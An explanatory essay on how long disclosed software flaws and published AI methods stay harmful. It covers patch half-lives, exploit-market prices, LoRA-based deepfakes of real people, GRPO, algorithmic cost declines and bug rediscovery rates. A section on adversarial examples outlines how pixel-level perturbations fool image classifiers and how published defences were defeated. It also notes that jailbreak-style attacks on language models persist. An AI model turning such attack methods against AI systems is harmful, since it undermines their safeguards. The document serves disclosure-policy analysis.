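A half-life gives the number of machines still open on a given day. To compare two disclosure plans, a finder also needs the exposure, which is the number of open machines added up over time. One machine open for ten days adds ten host-days, as do ten machines open for one day each.

Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 machines and has a half-life of 87 days. After t days, the number still open is 100,000 × 2^(−t/87). That leaves 50,000 after 87 days, 25,000 after 174 days and about 5,500 after a year. The total exposure is the area under this curve:

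100,000 × 87 / ln 2 ≈ 12.6 million host-days

The average machine stays vulnerable for about 126 days, which is the 87-day half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). The average is longer than the half-life because some machines stay vulnerable for much longer than 87 days.

Suppose another 5,000 machines have the flaw and nobody patches them for three years. They add 5,000 × 1,095, or about 5.5 million, host-days.

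| Time after disclosure | Ordinary machines still open | Never-patched machines | Exposure so far, ordinary (million host-days) | Exposure so far, never patched (million host-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | 50,000 | 5,000 | 6.28 | 0.44 |
| 1 year | 5,500 | 5,000 | 11.87 | 1.83 |
| 2 years | 300 | 5,000 | 12.51 | 3.65 |
| 3 years | 16 | 5,000 | 12.55 | 5.48 |

The machines that are never patched make up less than 5 per cent of the total but account for 30 per cent of the exposure over three years. They account for about 84 per cent of the exposure added in the second and third years combined.

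Treating a median patch time as a half-life is a simplification. The median is the time users take to patch half of the machines, whereas a half-life assumes that they also patch half of the remaining machines in every later period of the same length. In the Qualys data, patching slowed down. If the half-life of about 16 days had held, less than 2 per cent of machines would have been unpatched after 90 days, but 12 per cent were.

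The gap between the average and median patch times shows how large the error can be. With a constant half-life, the average is 1.44 times the median. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for Java programs, Qualys found that it was 5.4 times the median. Two flaws with the same median can therefore differ severalfold in exposure. For Follina, a Windows flaw, Qualys put the exposure at 33,000 host-days, 80 per cent of it outside the initial burst of patching.

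The calculation also assumes that attackers have an exploit from the first day. If they needed 63 days, Mandiant's average for 2018, users would have patched about 40 per cent of the machines by then. The exposure to a working exploit would be 7.6 million host-days instead of 12.6 million. If attackers needed only a week, the exposure would fall by about 5 per cent.

A finder with a real bug can replace each of these numbers. The vendor may know how many copies are in use and how quickly earlier updates reached them. The half-life will be much shorter for a browser that updates itself than for a router whose owner has to download a file. If the vendor has no data, it is sensible to run the calculation with half-lives of both 43 and 87 days, which gives 6.2 million and 12.6 million host-days for the same 100,000 machines.

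Host-days measure opportunity rather than damage. An unpatched laptop in a cupboard counts as much as an unpatched hospital server. They also count every day equally, although the number of attackers changes. The number of groups using the BeyondTrust flaw rose from one on day four to six by day seven. With an 87-day half-life, users would have patched only about 2 per cent of the machines in those three days. Attacks can therefore increase at first even as the number of targets falls. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study of 18 zero-days in which the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times after disclosure.

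### What criminals pay for old exploits

Criminals buy and sell exploits on underground forums, so prices offer another way to estimate how quickly a bug loses its value. Fuentes and Ding studied these forums for the security company Trend Micro from January 2019 to December 2020 and reported their results in *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*. An n-day is a flaw that is already public and has a patch.

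A flaw in storage devices made by Zyxel is a clear example. In February 2020, before there was a patch, a seller on a Russian-language forum asked $20,000 for an exploit. By May, after the patch, another seller was asking $10,000. In August a buyer offered up to $2,000. Taken at face value, these prices halved about every 55 days, but the first two are asking prices and the last is a buyer's offer, so the exploit's value may have fallen more slowly.

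Other prices fell more slowly or at about the same rate. An exploit for an operating-system flaw fell from $10,000 to $5,000 in two months. One for Magento, a program for running online shops, fell from $10,000 to $8,000 in a month and later to $7,000. Fuentes and Ding saw prices keep falling until they reached zero.

An exploit's price can fall to zero while many machines are still vulnerable, because exploits are easy to copy. Once several people are selling one, or someone posts it for free, nobody has to pay much. Fuentes and Ding point out that a lower price also lets criminals buy exploits they could not afford before. They found old exploits at $15 each, and subscriptions from $60 a month that did most of the work for less skilled customers. A falling price is good evidence that an exploit is no longer scarce, but weaker evidence that it is harmless.

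In *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk*, which covers January 2023 to January 2026, Fuentes and Lee found that the n-day market had recovered after Fuentes and Ding thought it was shrinking. Seventy per cent of requests were for flaws more than two years old, and most buyers who named a price were willing to pay at least $5,000 for an exploit for an old flaw.

The 70 per cent figure probably overstates how old the flaws were when buyers asked about them. A quarter of the requests concerned flaws from 2024, which leaves only about 5 per cent for other flaws less than two years old. Fuentes and Lee therefore seem to have counted age from the end of the study, so a 2023 request for a brand-new flaw would count as a request for an old one. The prices may be unreliable too. Fuentes and Lee give a range of $500 to $115,000 for sales listings, but their product list puts exploits for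 VMware's ESXi at more than $1 million, and nobody can confirm that an exploit works until they buy it.

Even so, some exploits keep some value for more than a year, because buyers will pay for an old exploit if it still works on machines they want to break into.

### Machines that stay open for years

Many internet-connected devices, such as cameras and storage boxes, are hard to patch or have no patches at all, according to Fuentes and Ding. In other cases a patch exists but owners ignore it. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware about two months before the outbreak of May 2017, yet WannaCry was still the malware family Trend Micro detected most often in 2020. In June 2021 more than 650,000 devices were still vulnerable to it.

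In February 2026, Fuentes and Lee used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found more than 270,000 systems that still had SMBGhost, a Windows flaw from 2020, and 88,652 that still had Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014. In January 2026, CISA added a 17-year-old flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack.

A single flaw can go through all these stages. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint as a zero-day in 2025, and that three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in July. Seven months later, Fuentes and Lee still found more than 18,000 open systems.

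A patch also does not recover what attackers have already taken, though it can keep out later intruders. Attackers broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite as early as August 2025, Help Net Security reports, and in September a group sent extortion emails to Oracle customers, claiming to have their documents. Intruders may also still be inside after the software is updated. Kutscher describes a hidden program called BRICKSTORM that attackers install on network equipment, where it routinely survives restarts and normal clean-up work. In some cases it stayed for nearly 400 days.

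These cases weaken the claim that disclosed bugs quickly become harmless, but the bugs still lose value as exposed machines break and owners replace them, usually with something that has newer software. If owners scrapped a fifth of the 5,000 never-patched machines in the example each year, about 2,560 would remain after three years and 540 after ten. Their half-life would be about three years instead of 87 days, but the total exposure would be finite, at around 8 million host-days.

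The number of vulnerable systems can occasionally grow, for instance when someone restores an old backup or installs an outdated copy of a program. Fuentes and Lee advise companies to keep checking for old flaws partly because systems change after the first clean-up. But these reintroduced flaws only slow the decline, since new copies normally come with the fix.

Stolen data is a stronger exception because it can stay useful long after the last vulnerable machine is gone. That harm comes from earlier attacks, though, and the bug itself gives an attacker no new victims once everyone has patched. For a finder, the first days after disclosure therefore matter more than their share of host-days suggests, because a patch on day ten does little for a machine that someone broke into on day three.

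### How AI changes both races

AI has made bugs easier to find and to exploit. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January to August. Greig reported that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

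They attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into exploits, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Attackers may find it easier to have a language model compare versions of a program and read the announcement than to look for an unknown flaw. Defenders also used AI in the BeyondTrust case, where an autonomous research agent found the bug.

Rapid7's figures are less alarming. It counted 8,539 new serious flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited ones held roughly steady at 40. Moody's thinks that high computing costs and restricted access to the best models still hold back large automated campaigns, but expects these limits to be temporary. Poireault reports that Moody's cited a UK AI Security Institute estimate that freely downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the leading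 ones in cyber ability.

AI can help programmers find and fix flaws as they write code, and Moody's (2026) expects this to reduce the number that reach users. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco has released small models called Antares that locate known vulnerabilities in a codebase. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the company's Gemini models as a defence against automated attackers.

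Even when a fix is written faster, someone still has to test it, choose a time when the system can be offline to install it, and deal with anything that breaks. More discoveries also mean more updates for the same staff. In 2026, Microsoft broke its record for the number of security fixes in a monthly release three months in a row. Abbasi reports that the number of cases linked to CISA's catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, partly because Qualys was covering more organisations. The median time to close one stayed at nine days and organisations closed more than ever, but the backlog still grew.

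Companies can also protect machines before they patch them. Fuentes and Ding recommend virtual patching, which blocks known exploits without changing the program. Silvanovich mentions vendors that temporarily switch off the flawed part of a program. Either measure can be quicker than a full update, and virtual patching can also help with equipment that will never get one.

Attackers have less to gain from further speed than users do. Once an exploit appears on the same day as the patch, attackers cannot start any earlier by reading patches faster, though AI may still help them attack more machines at once. Users could still patch much faster. If automation reduced the half-life from 87 days to 20, the exposure of the 100,000 ordinary machines would fall from 12.6 million host-days to 2.9 million. The 5,000 machines that nobody patches would still add 5.5 million over three years, so isolating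 or replacing them would then reduce exposure more than speeding up ordinary updates further.

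## How long published AI methods and attack techniques stay useful

Unlike a software bug, a training method does not run out of vulnerable machines. Publishing one still may not do permanent harm, because a method can keep working long after better ones exist, or without enabling anyone to do much harm.

Suppose a program imitated voices well enough in 2019 to trick an employee into making a payment. It would sound crude beside today's programs, but it could still trick someone at a company that has not changed how it approves payments. The old program is therefore no safer now that better ones exist. The SHA-1 attack, by contrast, became less harmful because its targets changed.

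A finder needs to ask separately whether a method will still work, whether it will still be the best available, and whether it will still cause harm. Researchers tend to notice when a method stops being the best, because they switch to a better one. Whether people can still use it to do harm matters more for the decision to publish, and that depends mainly on the targets.

### Low-rank adaptation

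Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to adjust a large AI model for a particular purpose using fewer computing resources. Researchers at Microsoft published it in June 2021, when the usual method was fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and changes all its parameters. Each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, took up 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small correction to them.

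Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Call one of these matrices W. Fine-tuning in effect adds another matrix of the same size, ΔW. Hu and colleagues guessed that the useful part of ΔW was simple enough to write as the product of two much thinner matrices:

W + ΔW = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, can be very small. A matrix in GPT-3 can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, so ΔW would contain about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together contain 98,304, about 1,500 times fewer. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only A and B.

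Hu and colleagues saved more storage and memory by correcting only some of the matrices. The file for one adjusted version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In their tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning and sometimes better. They also released their code.

Other researchers quickly extended the method. Three years later, *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) described exponential growth in the number of papers about it. Some improved LoRA's results on particular tasks or made it even more efficient. Others combined several corrections so that a model could handle a new task, or trained corrections without collecting everyone's private data in one place.

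People also began to share finished corrections, known as LoRA modules, which others can download and use without knowing how to train them. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) mentions a growing number of these modules on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and Hugging Face, a larger site for models of all kinds.

### Modules that depict real people

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on language models. In 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download and run on their own computers. A LoRA module trained on photographs of one person lets such a generator make new pictures of that person, including sexual ones, without their consent.

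*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, studies how easily people could get deepfake models, using data up to December 2024.

The study began with Civitai, where creators can tag a model "Celebrity" if it depicts a real person. It found 34,439 models with this tag, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Eighty per cent also had a LoRA tag. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

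Next, the researchers collected 15,349 versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled each version by hand, based on its name and description. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Finally, they read the two sites' rules and the instructions that users shared. Some creators had needed only 20 pictures of a person to make a version, and one video tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a consumer computer with a good graphics card.

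Hawkins and colleagues did not count sexual images. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures, and they had to infer each model's purpose from its description. On Civitai, 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude", but the site forbids sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of images, since one download could produce thousands or none. The study left out models shared privately. It is good evidence that such models were easy to find, but weaker evidence of how much abuse they caused.

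The first "Celebrity" model appeared on Civitai 17 months after the LoRA paper. In December 2024, three and a half years after the paper, users uploaded almost 2,400 of these models. Uploads had jumped that August, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, which made more convincing pictures. By December, 44 per cent of new LoRA modules for Flux on Civitai depicted identifiable people. A half-life makes no sense for this period, because LoRA became more useful for making such images as image generators improved.

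LoRA was only one of the causes. People had made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before LoRA, and the recent growth also depended on image generators that anyone could download and sites that would host the modules. A reviewer reading a paper in 2021 about storing language models in less space could hardly have predicted all of this. The method also has many harmless uses, so its misuse doesn't prove that Microsoft should have kept it secret.

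For fake pictures of real people, it matters little whether a method is the best available. Mao and colleagues list many improvements on the original LoRA, but these do not protect a woman whose face appears in a fake picture. She also has no equivalent of a software patch. The available defences act on the people who make and distribute the modules. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models and that one of them had uploaded 975, so banning a few users could reduce the supply. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images. Neither measure removes the copies that people have already downloaded.

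### GRPO and its successors

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to score, so that training can reward attempts that do better than expected. As *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, GRPO saves computing and memory by removing this second model. It has the main model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its score, called the advantage, is

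A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for a right answer and about −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Clipping limits the size of each change so that the model doesn't change too abruptly.

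DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a reasoning model that it released in January 2025 for anyone to download. Other researchers soon began correcting the method's weaknesses. For example, a model learns nothing from a question if its eight answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. A successor called DAPO avoids this by changing which questions the model trains on. According to *F-GRPO* (2026), DAPO also loosens the upper clipping limit, so that training can do more to raise the probability of unlikely words. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes another successor, GSPO, which measures how much the model has changed over a whole answer instead of word by word.

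Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. In the example above, a right answer would have an advantage of 0.75 instead of 1.73. *Range-GRPO* (October 2026) built a further method on Dr. GRPO, and *Follow the Winners* (October 2026) noted that many other variants exist.

The 2024 version of GRPO still works but is no longer an obvious first choice. All these successors keep its main idea, which is to compare several answers to the same question. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a whole line of work fits this case well, because anyone deciding in 2024 whether to publish GRPO was also deciding whether other people could start improving it.

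GRPO's contribution to harm is harder to trace than LoRA's. A LoRA module is a separate file, often named after its target, whereas GRPO changes the model itself and leaves no such label. GRPO also makes a model better at whatever the scoring program rewards, which could be solving equations or breaking into computers. Its danger therefore depends on the model someone starts with and the task they choose to reward.

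### How fast the computing cost falls

Improvements like these accumulate. Researchers usually estimate their combined effect by tracking the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed result, such as a particular test score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared 231 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It found that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

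The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, a two- to sixfold reduction each year, based on a 2024 study. Newer estimates vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the cost of running models to estimate an improvement of about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper chips. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled one estimate of this kind with three based on training and arrived at about 2.5-fold.

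Other estimates are far higher. Anson Ho's best guess for training is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold (Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, February 2026). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured how quickly developers could match results that others had already achieved.

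| Source | What becomes cheaper | Reduction in a year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Running a model, combined with training estimates | About 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, 231 models | Training a language model | About 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model | About 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All stages of training | About 10-fold | 3.6 months |
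| MIRI | Training a model that catches up with earlier ones | About 60-fold | 2 months |

Suppose a dangerous ability costs $10 million to train into a model today, and a small criminal group could afford $10,000. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold, which is about ten halvings. Even if chips don't get cheaper, that takes more than six and a half years at one halving every eight months, three years at Ho's rate and 20 months at MIRI's. More people can afford the ability every year as its price halves, whereas a bug's number of targets halves over time.

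The exact rates are not reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold, but its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it called the method "quite unreliable". Ho notes that developers often don't disclose how much computing they used, and that the estimates don't fully capture improvements in the later stages of training, where developers use GRPO.

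New algorithms may also account for less of the fall than they appear to. Ho thinks that much of it comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. In a related technique, distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing used to train the original. A developer can save money this way only after someone else has built the larger model, which is one reason catching up can be much cheaper than leading.

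Small groups may also benefit less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed most of the measured progress to the move from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to Transformers. The larger the model, the more computing this change saved. Ho reports that in the experiments a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. If other important improvements follow the same pattern, a rate of progress measured on the largest models will exaggerate how quickly a group with a small budget can catch up. But the experiments used far less computing than today's leading models, so the pattern may not hold at full scale.

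### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs need not gradually make everyone equal. In 2017, training a program to recognise the pictures in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Far more people could then afford a program of that quality (what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect), but anyone who still had $1,000 to spend could train a much better program than before (the performance effect).

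Suppose three developers have training budgets of $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion. A new ability costs $1 billion to reach, and the cost falls tenfold a year. The middle developer can afford it after two years and the smallest after four. But after two years, the richest developer's $1 billion achieves what would have cost $100 billion at the start. If more computing still leads to better models, the richest developer will have gained other new abilities by the time the others reach this one.

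The largest developers are likely to discover a dangerous ability first, which gives them some time to warn others or prepare a defence before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, using the strongest models to find software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. A dangerous ability would then do less harm by the time more people had it.

The argument is weaker once a technology is good enough for its purpose. Pilz and colleagues mention programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gives little advantage. Similarly, once a fake picture looks real, a large company's better image generator does nothing to protect the person in it. Pilz and colleagues also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may keep an advantage even over defenders with better models.

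In the simplest version of the argument, every developer has the same methods and only the budgets differ. In practice, large developers keep some methods private, which widens their lead. Publishing one of these methods narrows the lead, and releasing a trained model narrows it further.

### A decade of adversarial examples

Attacks on AI systems have a long enough history to test whether defenders eventually catch up. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to make these altered pictures, called adversarial examples. The method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. In their best-known example, it made a classifier mistake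 a panda for a gibbon.

Attackers soon got better results by repeating the calculation in many small steps. Researchers proposed many defences, but most failed when examined closely. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading AI conference, and defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more. Many of these defences only made the attacker's calculation harder to carry out, and attackers could get round that by calculating differently.

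One defence, adversarial training, has lasted. Developers attack their own classifier during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered pictures. On a standard collection of small images, the best classifiers trained this way improved from getting fewer than half of the altered pictures right in 2017 to nearly three-quarters in 2024. The method takes a lot of extra computing, and about one attack in four still succeeds.

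The method from 2014 still fools a classifier that has no defences. It is no longer the best attack, and it is much weaker against systems that have had adversarial training. Most of the published attacks using this method, like those using Rowhammer, were experiments by researchers, so how long either technique has lasted is poor evidence of how much harm it has done. Attacks on language models have also persisted. Developers block particular versions, but the underlying weakness remains.

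### How old methods lose their value

Some methods become useless because people abandon the systems they belong to. A trick that speeds up the training of LSTMs is of little use to anyone training a Transformer. Most published training methods probably become obsolete this way. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the progress since LSTMs, most of the gain came from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations in the comparison added very little. A finder with a modest improvement to a current type of model can reasonably expect it to be forgotten within a few years.

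An abandoned system may still be harmful. GPT-2 can write spam as well as it could in 2019, but withholding it today would protect nobody because spammers have better models. When attackers switch to a better method, the old publication contributes less to the harm, but the harm continues or gets worse. A finder who sees a method fall out of use should find out whether its users gave up or found something better.

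Defences can reduce the harm from an AI method even when the method still works. Someone who can imitate a chief executive's voice gains little if the company confirms every payment by calling back on a known number. The company can do this without changing the voice program, and the check would work equally well against a better one. For many AI methods, such changes are the nearest thing to a patch. They spread unevenly because each company has to decide for itself, and for some harms nobody has found a comparable change. People depicted in fake sexual images have no procedure they could tighten, so they depend on websites and the law. Hawkins and colleagues note that the British government had signalled that it would criminalise creating such images, where earlier rules covered only sharing them.

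A finder can therefore estimate how long a method will stay harmful by asking who would have to change what. It may stay harmful for a year or two if a few banks need to change one procedure, and probably much longer if millions of people would have to stop trusting photographs. These are guesses, and there are no records like those for software patching to check them against.

### Can people forget how to do something dangerous?

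In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi proposed that people could lose the ability to build even nuclear weapons, and that the weapons might in this sense be "uninvented".

Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they defined explicit knowledge as information that someone can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it from one another and through practice, as they learn to ride a bicycle.

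MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised their case for general readers in The Independent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. If people with these skills retired without training successors, the surviving documents would not be enough, and a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent part of it.

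An American experiment is a partial counterexample. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, and they succeeded. But they only had to produce a design, so the experiment did not test the manufacturing skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi considered important. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as just one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with removing its materials and institutions and setting up new ways of governing what remains, which suggests that governments would have to bring about that loss deliberately.

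AI training involves tacit knowledge too. Pilz and colleagues point out that training a very large model is a difficult engineering job, and that a group with enough computing power but no experienced researchers may still fail. If a laboratory's staff left, their unpublished knowledge of how to keep such a run from going wrong could be lost.

The argument is much weaker for methods with published code. Hu and colleagues released a program with their LoRA paper that people can run without fully understanding the method. Grover's published code gave the two students who rebuilt GPT-2 a similar shortcut. A finished LoRA module takes even less skill to use, because the file already contains the result of someone else's training, whereas nobody can download a working bomb.

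AI is also starting to supply the skills that a newcomer lacks. Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software and research tasks that leading models complete half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. A model that can do such work can help someone understand an old paper, repair code that no longer runs and find out why a training run failed. It may still need some help, since succeeding half the time is not very reliable over a long project, but it replaces some of the experienced colleagues that a beginner would once have needed. It is easier for AI to carry out a method described in a paper than to rediscover one that nobody has published.

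A language model can explain how to machine a metal part, but someone still needs the physical skill to do it. Making advanced computer chips also depends on equipment and experience that few companies have. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument may therefore still apply to the hardware behind AI, but it applies much less to a small method with a clear paper, working code and thousands of users.

### Export controls and technology that is already public

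On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

China's commerce ministry explained its proposed changes to export controls in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) ("Commerce ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export"), published by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The ministry wants to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. From its description, the exemption for published technology seems to cover both, so a company could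 freely export a method that someone had already published.

The ministry says the exemption will help international exchange. It has not officially found that publication is irreversible, but a licence would achieve little once anyone abroad can read the paper. The exemption also makes the publication date very important, because a method may need a licence before publication but not after. The ministry would do little to hinder publication either, since it proposes to license open-source releases of AI technology almost automatically.

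The ministry also promises to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect Chinese companies, since competitors have little to gain from an outdated method. But the ministry also gives preventing misuse as a reason for the controls, and removal makes less sense for that purpose, because an outdated program for disguising malicious code can still help that code get into a hospital whose defences are just as old.

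## How long a withheld finding stays secret

A training method can stay useful for decades, but keeping it secret prevents harm only until attackers get it some other way. They may work it out themselves, steal it, or read it in somebody else's paper. Suppose criminals would need two years to invent a method of imitating voices. If a researcher publishes it today, the criminals get it two years early. They would have had it after that anyway, so most of the harm they do later isn't a result of the publication, even if the method works for another fifty years.

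The head start is how much sooner attackers get the knowledge because of publication, which is two years in this example. Publishing can therefore add only a limited amount of harm, even if the finding never expires. The limit is not exact, because other people also start improving the method two years earlier, and attackers may benefit from those improvements long afterwards.

The head start also varies by attacker. An intelligence service might have invented the voice method within months, while a small gang might have waited many years for someone to sell it a finished program. Shevlane and Dafoe warn researchers against considering only the most capable attackers, who are most likely to manage without the paper.

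Nobody can observe how long attackers would have taken to discover a published finding on their own. The nearest evidence is the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws or methods that someone else independently discovers within a given period. If that rate is a constant 10 per cent a year, a secret has a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of lasting five years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten.

### Two studies of rediscovered bugs

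Governments keep some software flaws secret so they can use them against their targets. Critics object that someone else may find the same flaws and use them against the public. In 2017 two American teams tried to measure how often different parties find the same flaw.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 exploits for the research organisation RAND. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that RAND called BUSBY. In a joint presentation of the two studies, Herr, Ablon and colleagues described BUSBY as a proxy for a nation-state.

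More than half of the exploits Ablon and Bogart studied were still unknown to the public when the data ended, so they used survival analysis to estimate how long exploits stay secret. They estimated that an exploit stayed unknown for 6.9 years on average after its discovery. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than 9.5 years. They found nothing that reliably predicted how long an exploit would stay unknown, although their sample may have been too small to reveal a predictor.

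RAND also calculated how much of the group's stock of vulnerabilities other people had found and disclosed. The median was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 5.7 per cent over a year, and the share over all 14 years together was 40 per cent. The yearly figure varied a lot, and an average life of 6.9 years would correspond to about 13 per cent a year if the rate were constant. An estimate based on the RAND data should probably allow for the whole range from 6 to 13 per cent a year.

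Even that range may be too low, because Ablon and Bogart could see only public disclosures. They would still have counted one of BUSBY's flaws as secret if a hostile government had found it and kept quiet.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates in *Taking Stock*. They examined records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, and looked for flaws that two separate parties had reported. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

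These figures come from a revised version of the study, published in October 2017. The July version wrongly counted some duplicate records that Google's testing software created and some repeat reports by the same person. Correcting this lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. In the July version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revision left out a thought experiment about intelligence agencies' vulnerabilities.

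The two studies differ more over short periods than in their headline rates. If 60 per cent of Chrome's rediscoveries came in the first month, other people found about 6.5 per cent of its flaws in that month. In the RAND data, the median rediscovery rate over three months was below 1 per cent.

Much of the gap probably arises because different people were looking for the flaws. People who report browser flaws tend to study the same popular products and often use similar methods, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different methods, such as analysing a program by hand. BUSBY's collection also contained only flaws that someone had managed to exploit, whereas a browser's records include many that nobody has exploited.

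BUSBY's flaws could also be rediscovered over a longer period, sometimes years. The browser studies mostly captured rediscoveries in the first weeks or months, because few people have a reason to report a flaw again once the vendor has fixed it.

Someone who found a Chrome flaw with a common fuzzing tool should therefore have expected someone else to find it soon, even in 2017. The RAND figures were a better guide for someone who had spent months studying an unusual program by hand. But a flaw that had stayed secret for a long time could still be found within the next year. Herr and colleagues mention that Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within a few days of each other.

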